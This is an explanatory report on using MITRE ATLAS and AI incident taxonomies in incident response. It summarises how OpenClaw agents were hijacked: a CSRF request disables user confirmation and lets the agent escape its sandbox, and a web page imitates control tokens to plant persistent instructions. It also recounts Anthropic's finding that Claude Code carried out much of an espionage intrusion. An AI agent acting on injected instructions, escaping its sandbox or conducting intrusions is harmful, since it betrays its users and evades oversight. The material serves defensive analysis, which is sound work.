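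The one-click takeover starts with an ordinary web flaw. The crafted page makes the user's browser send a request to OpenClaw's local gateway, a trick called cross-site request forgery. The request changes the agent's configuration, which lets the attacker turn off user confirmation of its actions. The agent then escapes its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to confine it, and runs commands on the computer itself. In ATLAS terms, the path goes from User Execution: Malicious Link, through Modify AI Agent Configuration, to Escape to Host. The attack takes milliseconds, so a responder will see only the aftermath. The flaw has an entry in CVE, the public list of software vulnerabilities, and MITRE ties it to particular versions of OpenClaw, so updating the software would presumably fix it.

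Updating is less likely to be enough for the remote-control attack that researchers at the security company HiddenLayer demonstrated. Instructions hidden in a web page imitate the control tokens that OpenClaw uses to structure its model's input. The model treats them as legitimate control text and calls a tool that can run any command. The resulting script adds further instructions to the agent's future system prompts. The attacker can then issue orders from a remote server, so blocking the web page alone would leave the attacker in control.

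MITRE drew the four cases as one graph and looked for recurring techniques. The most common were direct and indirect prompt injection, invoking the agent's tools, and modifying its configuration. In *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, Sundar (2026) calls these "chokepoint techniques" that attackers rely on.

"Chokepoint" is slightly too strong a word here, because a chokepoint is a step that every path has to cross, and none of these techniques clearly appears in all four cases. According to MITRE's summary, the one-click takeover changes the agent's settings without any prompt injection, so even a perfect defence against injected prompts would not have stopped it. Four cases are also very few, and researchers' demonstrations may not resemble criminals' attacks. The frequent techniques are still a reasonable place to start, because a control on tool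 use would interrupt several of the paths.

MITRE counted seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw" but did not mark which ones they were. "Unique" is hard to take literally, since MITRE also found that attackers or researchers had already used all the techniques elsewhere. Its table of techniques also included several that had been in ATLAS since September 2025, such as poisoning an agent's memory, modifying its configuration and stealing data through its tools.

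The same table lists mitigations, but the entry is "Still Under Investigation" for the three techniques that make up the one-click takeover: the malicious link, the configuration change and the escape to the host. When MITRE published the investigation, a team could have used ATLAS to describe that attack from beginning to end but would have found no mitigation for any of its main steps.

### What a responder can do with it

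Suppose the retailer whose assistant emailed order histories to a stranger has established that the assistant did so after retrieving a product review that contained hidden instructions. The matching ATLAS entries are indirect prompt injection and Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation. The retailer can then check whether the attacker also used the techniques in neighbouring entries.

| ATLAS technique | Question for the retailer | Where to look |
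|---|---|---|
| Discover AI Agent Configuration: Tool Definitions | Did someone first get the assistant to list its tools? | Chats from the weeks before the review appeared |
| AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory | Did the review leave instructions in the assistant's memory? | Entries written since the assistant first read it |
| Credentials from AI Agent Configuration | Could the assistant read any keys, and did it? | Tool calls that opened configuration files |
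| Modify AI Agent Configuration | Has anyone weakened the assistant's settings? | The configuration's version history |
| Data from AI Services: RAG Databases | Did the attacker take anything besides orders? | Retrieval logs for the affected sessions |

This is probably the best use of ATLAS during an incident. Teams tend to stop looking once they find one cause, and going through the list is an easy way to keep them looking a little longer. MITRE supplies only the tactics in the left-hand column, so the team has to work out the questions and the evidence from its own system. The attacker may have skipped most of the stages, so a tactic with no matching evidence doesn't mean the logs are incomplete.

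Investigators may be unable to answer some questions about an incident. MITRE found that OpenClaw stored text from web pages, users' commands and the output of skills in the same way, without trust levels or expiry dates. Someone investigating memory poisoning in such an agent would have to judge each entry by its content alone.

ATLAS also provides common names for attack techniques. If the retailer tells its model provider which technique it has seen, the provider can look it up. OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, a community-maintained draft, uses ATLAS to organize the threats to the agent and its skill marketplace. Outside researchers who report a flaw in ATLAS terms can therefore match it to a threat the maintainers have already described.

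Teams can also practise before an incident. Cunningham and Dotter describe scripts for imitating a prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot, which MITRE plans to release and connect to Caldera, its tool for simulating attacks. Running one would show the retailer whether its logs contain the information needed to answer the questions in the table.

The mitigations are less useful in the middle of an incident, because MITRE means them to prevent attacks from succeeding. Some can double as containment. For exfiltration through an agent's tools, ATLAS lists human approval of the agent's actions and limits on tool use when the agent is handling untrusted data, and the retailer could switch on either that afternoon. ATLAS also lists "Generative AI Guardrails" for exfiltration, as it does for prompt injection, memory poisoning and data destruction, but it doesn't indicate how well they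 work. That is a serious omission, given how unevenly the detectors in Liu's tests performed.

### Adversary, severity and response

Each of the sixteen tactics in the July 2026 release is defined by what "the adversary" is doing or trying to do. If the retailer's assistant invents a refund policy without anyone prompting it to, no technique fits. A technique can also seem to fit an accident. An employee's careless edit to the assistant's settings looks much like Modify AI Agent Configuration, and a team that applies that label too early could spend days looking for an intruder who doesn't exist. The team should establish that there was an attacker before mapping the incident to ATLAS.

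The catalogue also doesn't rank incidents by severity. Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation is the correct label whether the assistant leaked one order or a million. The maturity levels don't measure severity either, since they describe the technique's history rather than the harm to the current victim. MITRE's OpenClaw investigation uses maturity as a rough guide to how likely an attack is in practice, which is defensible for planning but doesn't help once the attack has happened.

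ATLAS classifies harm by kind but not by severity. Its Impact tactic has a technique called External Harms, whose sub-techniques include financial, reputational, societal and user harm. MITRE's 2023 fact sheet mentions a case study in which an attack on a foreign tax authority's facial recognition system led to losses of more than $77 million. An analyst could label that as financial harm, but ATLAS has no scale for comparing it with, say, the exposure of ten thousand medical records.

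ATLAS also leaves out response steps, such as whom to call, what to preserve and when to restore the service. A team has to take those from SP 800-61r3, CoSAI or its own playbooks. Ideally, it will have added ATLAS identifiers to the playbooks in advance, so that responders can look up the procedure for a technique.

### Is there detection guidance yet?

ATT&CK now contains a lot of material on detection. Version 18, released in October 2025, replaced its older detection notes with detection strategies and analytics, as Expert Insights' *MITRE Reveals “Detection Overhaul” In ATT&CK v18* explains. A detection strategy outlines an approach to spotting one technique, and an analytic provides the logic for a particular platform. A year later, the part of ATT&CK that covers company networks had 703 strategies and 1,770 analytics.

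ATLAS doesn't appear to offer anything comparable. The description of MITRE's *ATLAS Data*, the repository behind the website, lists tactics, techniques, mitigations and case studies, but no separate detection entries. The technique records in the July 2026 release don't include them either. The closest match is a mitigation called AI Telemetry Logging, which advises keeping logs but doesn't provide a rule for finding an attack in them.

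ARMO makes the same criticism, calling ATLAS a taxonomy and "not a detection plan". It argues that a company can't practically answer whether it has "covered" prompt injection until someone translates the technique into signals that monitoring software can collect. ARMO is a vendor that publishes such a translation, so it benefits from the gap, but its criticism is sound.

The retailer might translate Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation into a rule that raises an alert when the assistant sends order data to an address that doesn't belong to the customer in that session. The rule has to combine the tool call, the session identifier and the customer record. Writing it requires no knowledge of ATLAS beyond the technique's name, so much of the work remains after the mapping.

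A large number of mapped rules can also be misleading. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense examined 144 Windows detection rules and concluded that ATT&CK labels alone don't show how deep or how good the detection is. If that is true for Windows, where defenders have decades of practice, a dashboard showing "ATLAS coverage" for an AI agent deserves even more suspicion.

### How NIST's taxonomy differs

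NIST AI 100-2, a reference work on adversarial machine learning by Vassilev and colleagues, covers many of the same attacks as ATLAS. ATLAS arranges them by the attacker's progress from one stage to the next, whereas AI 100-2 classifies them by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack occurs, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

ATLAS treats the planted review as one step in a sequence that may include reconnaissance before it and exfiltration after it. NIST AI 100-2 classifies it as an indirect prompt injection that violates privacy, carried out against a generative system in use by someone who controls a text the model reads but knows nothing about its weights. The ATLAS description helps the retailer search for other steps, while NIST's classification helps it rule out things the attacker could not have done. Someone who can only post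 reviews could not have altered the provider's training run, so this evidence gives the retailer no reason to suspect the weights.

AI 100-2 explains how attacks and defences work in more detail than ATLAS and cites the research behind them. This makes it more useful than an ATLAS mitigation to a team deciding whether a proposed repair is likely to hold. But it focuses on attacks on the AI itself and contains little about the stolen password or unpatched server that may have let the attacker in. ATLAS includes those steps and links them to ATT&CK. ATLAS is also updated more often than AI 100-2, which NIST issues in occasional editions.

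ATLAS and NIST's glossary use "poisoning" differently. ATLAS has a technique called AI Agent Context Poisoning for tampering with an agent's memory or a conversation, which falls outside NIST's definition of poisoning. ATLAS also spreads the term across categories, since MITRE mentions poisoning a model under AI Attack Staging and poisoned training data under Persistence. A team searching old incident records for "poisoning" will probably find very different events and need to check what the attacker changed in each one.

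### When AI is the attacker's tool

ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems. Using a chatbot to write malware for breaking into an ordinary network falls under ATT&CK instead, and in June 2026 the AI company Anthropic tested how well ATT&CK describes attackers who use AI this way. Its study, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned from its Claude models for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The study summarized what each account did, extracted the techniques and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques and sub-techniques.

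Most of the activity was preparation. About 69% of the accounts used Claude to develop capabilities, nearly always malware, and roughly 65% used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement inside a victim's network.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. It adds up to 35 points for the threat the person poses, up to 35 for the model's capacity to enable the harm, and up to 30 for actual or potential impact. The points are added because Anthropic wanted to know which accounts deserve attention, and a person who has built working malware deserves it even without a known victim. Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, which suits predicting whether an attack will succeed but makes the total zero if any factor is zero. If the malware builder scored 30 for threat, 30 for capacity and 0 for impact, the total would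 be 60 by addition and 0 by multiplication.

The number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its score, at 0.27, so it explains only about 7% of the variation (0.27² ≈ 0.07). The correlation for technical skill was almost the same, at 0.28. Lateral movement was the strongest marker, and the accounts that used Claude for it averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second.

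Anthropic chose accounts it had enough detail to map, so they may not be typical even of the people it banned, let alone of attackers who use other companies' models. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The score includes judgements about impact, so someone already moving through a victim's network will tend to score higher almost by definition. Claude itself graded the technical skill, although removing that component barely changed the ranking.

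For people who maintain catalogues, the study's most useful result is that an attacker with the maximum score of 100 used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than some low-risk ones. The attacker, whom Anthropic calls GTG-1002, ran an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. The campaign stood out because Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did most of the work. It mapped the victims' services, exploited a flaw in a public web server, collected keys and used them to move through a cloud network, choosing many of the steps itself. People set the strategy and directed the final download of data.

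All 13,873 observations fitted somewhere in ATT&CK, but it had no way to record that a machine was linking techniques together, deciding where to go next and acting without waiting for a person. Guru and colleagues propose new categories that cut across the existing techniques to record this, and said in June that Anthropic was discussing changes with MITRE.

The gap affects victims as well as people who catalogue attacks. A company that GTG-1002 had broken into would find remote logins with valid keys and archives of collected data in its logs. If the company labelled these with ATT&CK techniques, they would look like any other intrusion. The response team might then plan for a human attacker, who has to sleep and read the results of each command, and take a day to decide on containment when it has much less time. Timestamps may show that an agent carried out the attack, so the intervals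 between steps are worth recording along with the techniques.

MITRE has begun to extend ATT&CK in this direction. Version 20, released on 13 October 2026, adds what MITRE's *Updates* (2026) calls "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques", presumably meaning attacks on AI and attacks that use it. It also adds an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure to its list of campaigns. The enterprise part now has 227 techniques, 479 sub-techniques and 15 tactics. The extra tactic since Anthropic's study dates from April 2026, when MITRE split Defense Evasion into Stealth, for avoiding notice, and Defense Impairment, for damaging defences. The split didn't add a tactic for autonomy.

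As ATT&CK takes in more AI techniques, its boundary with ATLAS will become less clear, and their tactics already differ slightly. The July 2026 release of ATLAS still has Defense Evasion as a single tactic, linked to the old ATT&CK identifier. An attack that switches off an agent's confirmation step and then disables the antivirus software on the same computer would come under Defense Evasion in ATLAS and Defense Impairment in ATT&CK. Anyone comparing such cases over several years will need to know which catalogue and version each analyst used.

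## How do AI incident taxonomies classify what went wrong?

Incident taxonomies are broader than ATLAS because they cover accidents and misuse as well as attacks. Researchers designed most of them to sort past incidents, so that they and regulators could look for patterns. A responder can use them to find earlier cases similar to the current one, provided they know whether each taxonomy sorts by cause, harm or response.

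Many of these taxonomies depend on the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection modelled partly on the CVE list of software vulnerabilities. Volunteers and staff submit news articles and other public reports, which editors group into incidents.

### What counts as an AI incident?

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the AIID's working definition of an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system. Because the harm need only be alleged, an editor can list an incident without proving that the AI caused it. Near harm covers events that only luck or circumstance kept from hurting someone, such as Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. The AIID also lists "issues", which are harms that have not yet occurred or been detected.

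The definition in the OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) is narrower. The OECD is an intergovernmental body that advises its member countries on economic policy. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, quote the definition in full. The development, use or malfunction of an AI system must lead, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four kinds of harm:

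- injury or damage to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

The OECD calls a potential harm a "hazard", and the AIID's editors plan to align their term "issue" with it. Laws that require companies to report serious incidents mostly use even narrower definitions.

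Suppose a mail filter had stopped the retailer's help-desk assistant from emailing order histories to the stranger. The AIID could list this as an incident because it was a near harm. The OECD would classify it as a hazard. Under NIST's definition it could be an incident, since the attack put the data in imminent jeopardy. All three classifications are reasonable, but a company that counts incidents for its board needs to use one definition consistently.

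Harm and near misses can be hard to tell apart even within a single scheme. In an early set of 100 classified incidents on the AI Incident Database, annotators recorded 41 as harm caused, 15 as near misses and 44 as unclear.

It can be equally hard to decide whether AI was involved in the relevant sense. The AIAAIC Repository, another public collection, lists smog from gas turbines at a data centre belonging to the AI company xAI. In *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) object that no AI application produced the smog. This is sensible if the purpose is to learn how AI systems fail, but the smog might still qualify under the OECD's definition, which includes indirect environmental harm from developing or using AI.

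### Sorting by cause

Public reports seldom explain why an AI system failed. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, designed the Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) taxonomy to get round this by working from what is known to what is likely:

1. The annotator identifies the system's goal, such as translation or face recognition, which the reports nearly always reveal.
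2. The annotator looks up earlier incidents involving systems with the same goal, to see what methods those systems used.
3. Using these cases and expert knowledge, the annotator infers the method, such as a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models.
4. The annotator adds incidents with the same method and infers the technical causes of the failure. One example is concept drift, where the patterns a model learned no longer match the world.

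Annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential" and record the passages that support it and their reasoning. For the first 41 incidents, they assigned an average of 1.2 goals, 2.4 methods and 3.8 failure causes per incident, and marked 51% of the labels as potential.

A GMF entry is therefore closer to a list of possible causes than a diagnosis. The list is useful at the start of an investigation, because the retailer can test each possible cause against logs that the annotators never had. Counting causes across the database is riskier. Annotators base some guesses on earlier guesses about similar systems, so an explanation may become more common simply because people have already used it. GMF also fits badly when nothing technical failed. As Paeth and colleagues point out, a deepfake generator that produces a convincing fake of a politician is working as its designers intended.

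MIT's causal taxonomy is much simpler. It comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of risks drawn from published frameworks, and the AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* describes its three fields:

| Field | Values | Value for the hidden instructions in a review |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human, AI or other | Human, because a person wrote the instructions |
| Intent | Intentional, unintentional or other | Intentional |
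| Timing | Before deployment, after deployment or other | After deployment |

An invented refund policy would differ in the first two fields because it would be an unintentional act by an AI. Poisoned training data would differ only in timing. The fields match decisions a responder has to make, such as whether to look for an attacker and whether to involve the model's provider. But the responder may not know how to fill them in until the investigation is nearly over. The entity field can also be ambiguous, since a person wrote the instructions but the retailer's assistant sent the email.

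### Sorting by harm

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, developed a taxonomy of AI harm and applied it to AIID incidents between June 2022 and June 2024. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, an AI harm requires all four of these elements:

1. an entity that suffered the harm, such as a person or an organisation
2. a harm event, or a "harm issue" that could lead to one
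3. a direct link between the harm and the behaviour of a system
4. a system that meets CSET's definition of AI

CSET also separates tangible harm, which requires observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm, such as discrimination or a loss of privacy. Paeth and colleagues note that intangible harm often depends on social norms, and annotators may not be able to tell whether it definitely occurred or only might have.

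A substantial share of the database's incidents lack at least one of the four elements of CSET's definition. Annotators placed 82 incidents in the information and communication sector, and only 59 of them met the definition. The direct link is probably the hardest element to establish from a news article, and annotators can answer "maybe" when it is unclear.

If the retailer's assistant did send a customer's orders to a stranger, then under CSET's scheme the customer is the harmed entity, the disclosure is the event, and the assistant's email is the link. The classification is the same whether an attacker or a faulty prompt caused the disclosure, so it is useful for deciding who needs help but gives the engineers little idea of where to look.

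MIT's domain taxonomy covers a wider range of subjects. Its seven domains are:

- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
- human-computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harm
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

Sidhu and colleagues count 24 subdomains beneath these and group the scheme with the harm taxonomies, though not all of its categories describe harm. The retailer's leak therefore fits both "malicious actors and misuse", which describes who was responsible, and "privacy and security", which describes what was harmed.

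These domains don't indicate how severe an incident was. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* adds a severity score for ten types of harm, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), on a scale based on CSET's work. Such a score would help a team compare incidents. For a public incident, however, the score can be no more accurate than press reports of how many people were affected.

### Sorting by response

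*When AI Fails, What's Next* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) classifies what companies, courts and regulators did after an incident. It starts from another MIT scheme, the AI Risk Mitigation Taxonomy, which groups 831 measures from 13 published frameworks into 23 subcategories. Those frameworks mostly describe what organisations should do, but Popchanovska and colleagues wanted to find out what news reports show organisations doing.

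The researchers collected 9,705 entries from the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, with one news article for each entry. They used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to extract every action that followed each incident, and it found such actions in 6,902 entries. The model also drafted possible categories in batches. The researchers compared these drafts with MIT's subcategories by hand and created new subcategories from the drafts that didn't match.

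GPT-5-mini then labelled each entry with up to five subcategories. The researchers lost nine entries to formatting errors, which left 6,893 entries and 23,994 labels. The resulting AI Risk Response Taxonomy has 32 subcategories in eight categories. Nine of the subcategories are new, and seven of those belong to four new categories.

| Category | New subcategory | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operational process controls (existing) | Incident investigation | Microsoft investigated after its AI researchers accidentally exposed internal data |
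| Transparency and accountability controls (existing) | Training and supportive measures | Character.AI hired safety staff after a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide |
| Corrective and restrictive actions | System and feature restrictions | OpenAI changed how ChatGPT answers questions about personal challenges |
| Corrective and restrictive actions | Usage and access limitations | OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy |
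| Legal, regulatory and enforcement actions | Court and law enforcement interventions | A US court fined two lawyers and their firm over false citations from ChatGPT |
| Legal, regulatory and enforcement actions | Regulatory, policy and legal mandates | Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data |
| Financial, economic and market controls | Financial, economic and compensation remedies | Air Canada had to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed |
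| Financial, economic and market controls | Market access and commercial restrictions | Technology companies paused sales of facial recognition to police |
| Avoidance and denial | Denial and defensive-based actions | An executive publicly dismissed a protest |

The nine new subcategories account for about 40% of all labels. Incident investigation was the most common of the 32 subcategories in each of the three collections, with 2,250 labels in total. In each collection, 53% to 62% of entries had at least one label from the four new categories. Some of the additions overlap with MIT's original scheme, which already listed emergency shutdowns, so these figures don't mean that the scheme missed 40% of real responses.

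Denial accounts for 288 labels, or 1.2%. The label applies when the responsible organisation publicly rejects responsibility, denies that harm occurred or refuses to fix the problem. It also covers silence, long delays and concealment when the source reports them. It doesn't apply to a company that disputes a technical detail while making repairs.

Popchanovska and colleagues classify denial separately from responses that aim to reduce harm, because denial protects a reputation without addressing the cause. They argue that it can also prolong the harm by delaying information that regulators and courts need to act. They acknowledge that their count is probably too low, because journalists rarely report on silence.

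The taxonomy records responses as reported, whether or not they succeeded, so a company's promise to retrain its model gets a label even if the company never does it. The researchers also used only one article per incident, so the labels can miss later responses. For the AIID, they chose the first report linked to the incident, which may well have appeared before the lawsuit, the fine or the completed repair. Responders can use the taxonomy as a reminder of what other organisations may do next, but it doesn't show which response works best.

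### A common reporting form and a scheme for one sector

The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) sets out 29 criteria for what a report should contain and uses the OECD's definition of an incident. The framework is not binding, and countries can adapt their answers to their own laws. It is meant to help policymakers identify high-risk systems and compare incidents across borders and industries. The retailer would find it most useful after the emergency, when somebody has to describe the incident to people who know nothing about the assistant.

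Agarwal and Nene wanted more detail for telecommunications, energy and similar services. Their taxonomy for critical digital infrastructure classifies each incident in five ways:

| Dimension | Number of categories | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Incident type | 6 | Network disruption, security breach |
| Affected system | 6 | Core network, cloud infrastructure |
| Severity | 4 | From brief slowdowns to nationwide outages |
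| Cause of failure | 4 | AI misconfiguration, security vulnerability |
| Type of harm | 8 | Physical, economic, psychological |

The affected system and the severity are the most practical parts, because an operator can use them to decide which engineers to call and how urgently. Agarwal and Nene also propose a standard record that includes the application's version number, a field that neither the AIID nor AIAAIC had. Without the version number, other companies can't easily tell whether they run the same faulty software.

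The cause categories are less useful. "Predictive maintenance failure" is an incident type and "predictive maintenance error" is a cause, so a record could list both without explaining why the failure happened. A properly configured model that makes a bad decision also has no obvious category, unless the analyst blames its designers and chooses "human-related AI errors".

### CoSAI's two lists

CoSAI's framework classifies incidents for security teams. It contains two different lists, one with four classes in the executive summary and one with five in the main text. The table shows where some common incidents would go in each list.

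| Incident | Summary | Main text |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Security vulnerabilities | Data incidents |
| Stolen model | Security vulnerabilities | Model incidents |
| Crafted prompt that gets past a safeguard | Performance and robustness failures | Deployment incidents |
| Gradual loss of accuracy (model drift) | Performance and robustness failures | No clear category |
| Intruder with administrator access | No clear category | Infrastructure incidents |
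| Phishing email written with AI | Misuse and abuse | User interaction incidents |
| Biased output | Ethics, fairness and bias incidents | User interaction incidents |

The most worrying mismatch between the summary's list and the main text's is in how they classify crafted prompts. A team using the summary might file a prompt injection as a performance failure and send it to the engineers responsible for accuracy. CoSAI's triage instructions refer to the main text's list, so that list is the better one for a company to use. The main text describes all five of its classes as security incidents, though they include harmless questions that happen to produce profanity.

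*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) offers a more careful security scheme, based partly on calls with twelve experts. The scheme keeps separate but linked records for vulnerabilities and incidents, because one vulnerability can cause many incidents and one incident can involve several vulnerabilities. The retailer could record its assistant's weakness once and link each leak to it. Each vulnerability record also covers the model and its supply chain, which helps identify whom to warn. The European standards body ETSI chose the scheme in late 2025 as the basis for a standard on exchanging security information.

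Their definition of an AI security incident requires an event to affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system and to lead to one of the OECD's four kinds of harm. Under NIST's definition of a cybersecurity incident, losing control of confidential data is enough. A company could therefore have a cybersecurity incident involving its AI system that isn't an AI security incident, which is likely to confuse anyone filling in a form for each.

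### One breach under seven schemes

In 2023, a ChatGPT data breach exposed users' conversations and payment information. OpenAI traced it to a bug in an open-source library that the service used to handle stored user data. Italy's data protection authority temporarily stopped the company from processing Italian users' data, opened an investigation and gave OpenAI 20 days to report what it had done. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy but said it believed it complied with EU data protection law. It resumed the service that spring after correcting several violations.

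Popchanovska and colleagues classified the responses themselves. The other labels below follow from each scheme's definitions, and another analyst could reasonably choose differently.

| Scheme | Label | What it tells a responder | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMF | Goal: chatbot; method: transformer; failure: software bug | The fault was in code, so retraining won't help | Whose data leaked |
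| MIT causal | Human, unintentional, after deployment | There is probably no intruder to find | Which component failed |
| CSET | Harm to users' privacy; link to the AI's behaviour unclear | Who was harmed | How to stop the leak |
| MIT domain | Privacy and security | Privacy specialists should be involved | Whether the cause was an attack or a bug |
| OECD | Incident involving a breach of protected rights | Harm occurred, so this was more than a hazard | How serious it was |
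| CoSAI, main text | Data incident: data leakage | Confidential data reached the wrong people | Whether anyone intended it |
| AI Risk Response Taxonomy | Regulatory mandate; usage limitation; possibly denial | A regulator may intervene and access may have to stop | Whether the responses worked |

The CSET label depends on what counts as the AI system. The language model did not cause the leak of people's payment details, so an analyst who considers only the model would find no link to the harm and conclude that this was not an AI harm. An analyst who considers the whole service would conclude that it was.

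The denial label is also debatable. Popchanovska and colleagues treat OpenAI's statement that it complied with the law as a defensive response alongside its corrective ones. Their rules exclude from the label companies that dispute specific technical claims while making repairs, but a claim to have obeyed the law is broader than a technical dispute.

OpenAI's engineers could not have worked out from any of the seven labels that they needed to take the service offline, find the faulty library or check which accounts it had exposed. The GMF and MIT causal labels come closest to being useful during the emergency, but no one could have assigned them with confidence until someone found the bug.

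### Do different people choose the same labels?

Popchanovska and colleagues measured agreement more thoroughly than most. Two people labelled 300 entries without seeing each other's choices or the model's. The researchers compared the sets of labels with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels two sets share by the number of different labels across both. Identical sets score 1. If one person chooses "investigation", "shutdown" and "fine", and the other chooses "investigation", "shutdown" and "lawsuit", they share two of four labels, so the score is 0.5.

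| Comparison | Jaccard index, all labels pooled | Entries with identical labels |
|---|---|---|
| The two people | 0.66 | 27% |
| GPT-5-mini and annotator 1 | 0.76 | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini and annotator 2 | 0.81 | 55% |

The two people chose exactly the same labels for only about one entry in four. This level of agreement is adequate for describing thousands of entries, since many of the differences will involve one label out of several, but it is a weak basis for deciding what to do about a single incident, such as whether a company should notify a regulator.

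The model agreed with each person more closely than the people agreed with each other. Popchanovska and colleagues reasonably conclude that its labels are good enough for totals. But the people and the model all worked from the same list of actions, which GPT-5-mini had already extracted from the article, so the test could not show whether GPT-5-mini had missed a recall or a lawsuit.

The researchers checked the extraction separately by having another model, Claude Opus 5.5, compare 375 extracted statements with their sources. It judged 86.7% of them faithful. Most errors dropped a qualification or an attribution. For instance, "the company said it had fixed the fault" might become "the company fixed the fault".

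In tests by Bieringer and colleagues, different people consistently identified similar topics, but ChatGPT was of limited use for tagging incidents. Their form requires technical details about the model, its supply chain and the vulnerability, which are harder to extract from a short report than a list of responses is.

CSET tries to prevent disagreement by having two annotators classify each incident independently, followed by peer review. According to Paeth and colleagues, clearer definitions, examples and more specific questions reduced the differences but didn't remove them, partly because annotators have different cultural and personal experience. A company with several response teams can expect similar differences, and would benefit from having two people classify a few old incidents before it relies on the labels.

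### When do repeated failures count as one incident?

One fault in an AI product can affect many people, so the number of incidents depends on whether the company counts causes or victims. If the retailer's assistant reads one malicious review and leaks the orders of 400 customers over a weekend, the company could record one incident or 400.

Paeth and colleagues give several examples of how hard it is to decide what counts as one incident. The AI Incident Database (AIID) has separate entries for crashes involving the same models of car, but a single entry covers a US investigation into Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against many families, is also a single entry. Nobody knows exactly when the faulty algorithm came into use, and the harm continued long afterwards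 because some families lost their children to foster care.

In 2022, the AIID's developers proposed the term "variant" for an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI systems as a known one. A variant can be added briefly to an existing record. This works well when the cause is clear, but two crashes that look identical in news reports may have different faults.

It is safest for a responder to record the cause once and list every affected person and occurrence under it, as Bieringer and colleagues' linked records allow. The company can then report the number of causes or the number of people and occurrences affected. If it merges everything into one incident without such a list, it may not know later how many customers to notify.

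### Why the database's counts are not rates

*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) records 1,366 incidents in the AIID in March 2026, based on 5,499 reports, or about four reports per incident. By July the AIID had more than 1,500 incidents, according to Bieringer and colleagues, roughly twice as many as in 2024. The OECD's monitor had more than 16,600 entries that month.

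These figures don't show how often AI systems fail. A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of uses, and the database doesn't record uses. For example, a chatbot with 30 incidents and 100 million users would have three times as many incidents as one with 10 incidents and 5 million users, but a lower rate, at 0.3 per million users compared with 2 per million.

The number of failures is also unreliable. The AIID depends mainly on public sources, such as news articles and legal allegations, so it will miss most failures that companies fix quietly. Well-known products get more press coverage than obscure ones, and the total changes when editors merge or split similar cases. The growth in recorded incidents since 2024 may reflect more harm, more people using AI, more press interest or all of these.

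Press coverage also distorts the data on responses, because lawsuits and fines are public while engineers usually make technical repairs in private. Popchanovska and colleagues warn that this probably inflates the share of legal and financial responses in their data. They also did not remove duplicates of incidents that appear in more than one collection, so their 6,893 entries represent a smaller number of separate events.

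Searching the AIID by taxonomy label is also limited because annotators have classified only part of the collection. In 2024, when the database had just over 750 incidents, CSET's labels covered 214 and GMF's covered 188. Krawczyk and colleagues found in 2026 that most entries still had only the basic fields. Filtering by a GMF cause would exclude most of the database, so a responder looking for similar cases should search the full text too.

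### One common taxonomy or several?

Agarwal and Nene argue for a single standard. They found that the AIID had no fields for the sector or the application's name, while AIAAIC had none for the affected parties or a summary. A researcher therefore couldn't simply combine the two databases to find which groups were harmed most often in each industry. A common scheme would also let companies and regulators in different countries learn from each other's incidents without translating every label.

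The AIID hosts CSET's, GMF's and MIT's schemes side by side, on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. Sidhu and colleagues defend this variety because the schemes answer different questions. Engineers need to know the cause to prevent a repeat, while regulators need to know the harm to decide whom to protect. A single list for both would probably have overlapping categories, like MIT's domain taxonomy, where one leak can fit two categories.

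A fixed list can also become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues point out that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a list of AI methods that predates the transformer. Updating the list fixes that but makes old and new figures harder to compare.

The case for several taxonomies is stronger, provided they share a definition of an incident and a common set of facts. Definitions need to agree because they determine legal duties, but two sets of labels can coexist without causing anyone to break the law. Software could help connect the labels. Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026) developed a machine-readable vocabulary for describing AI systems and their risks in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, but they note that most existing risk taxonomies exist only as text in research papers.

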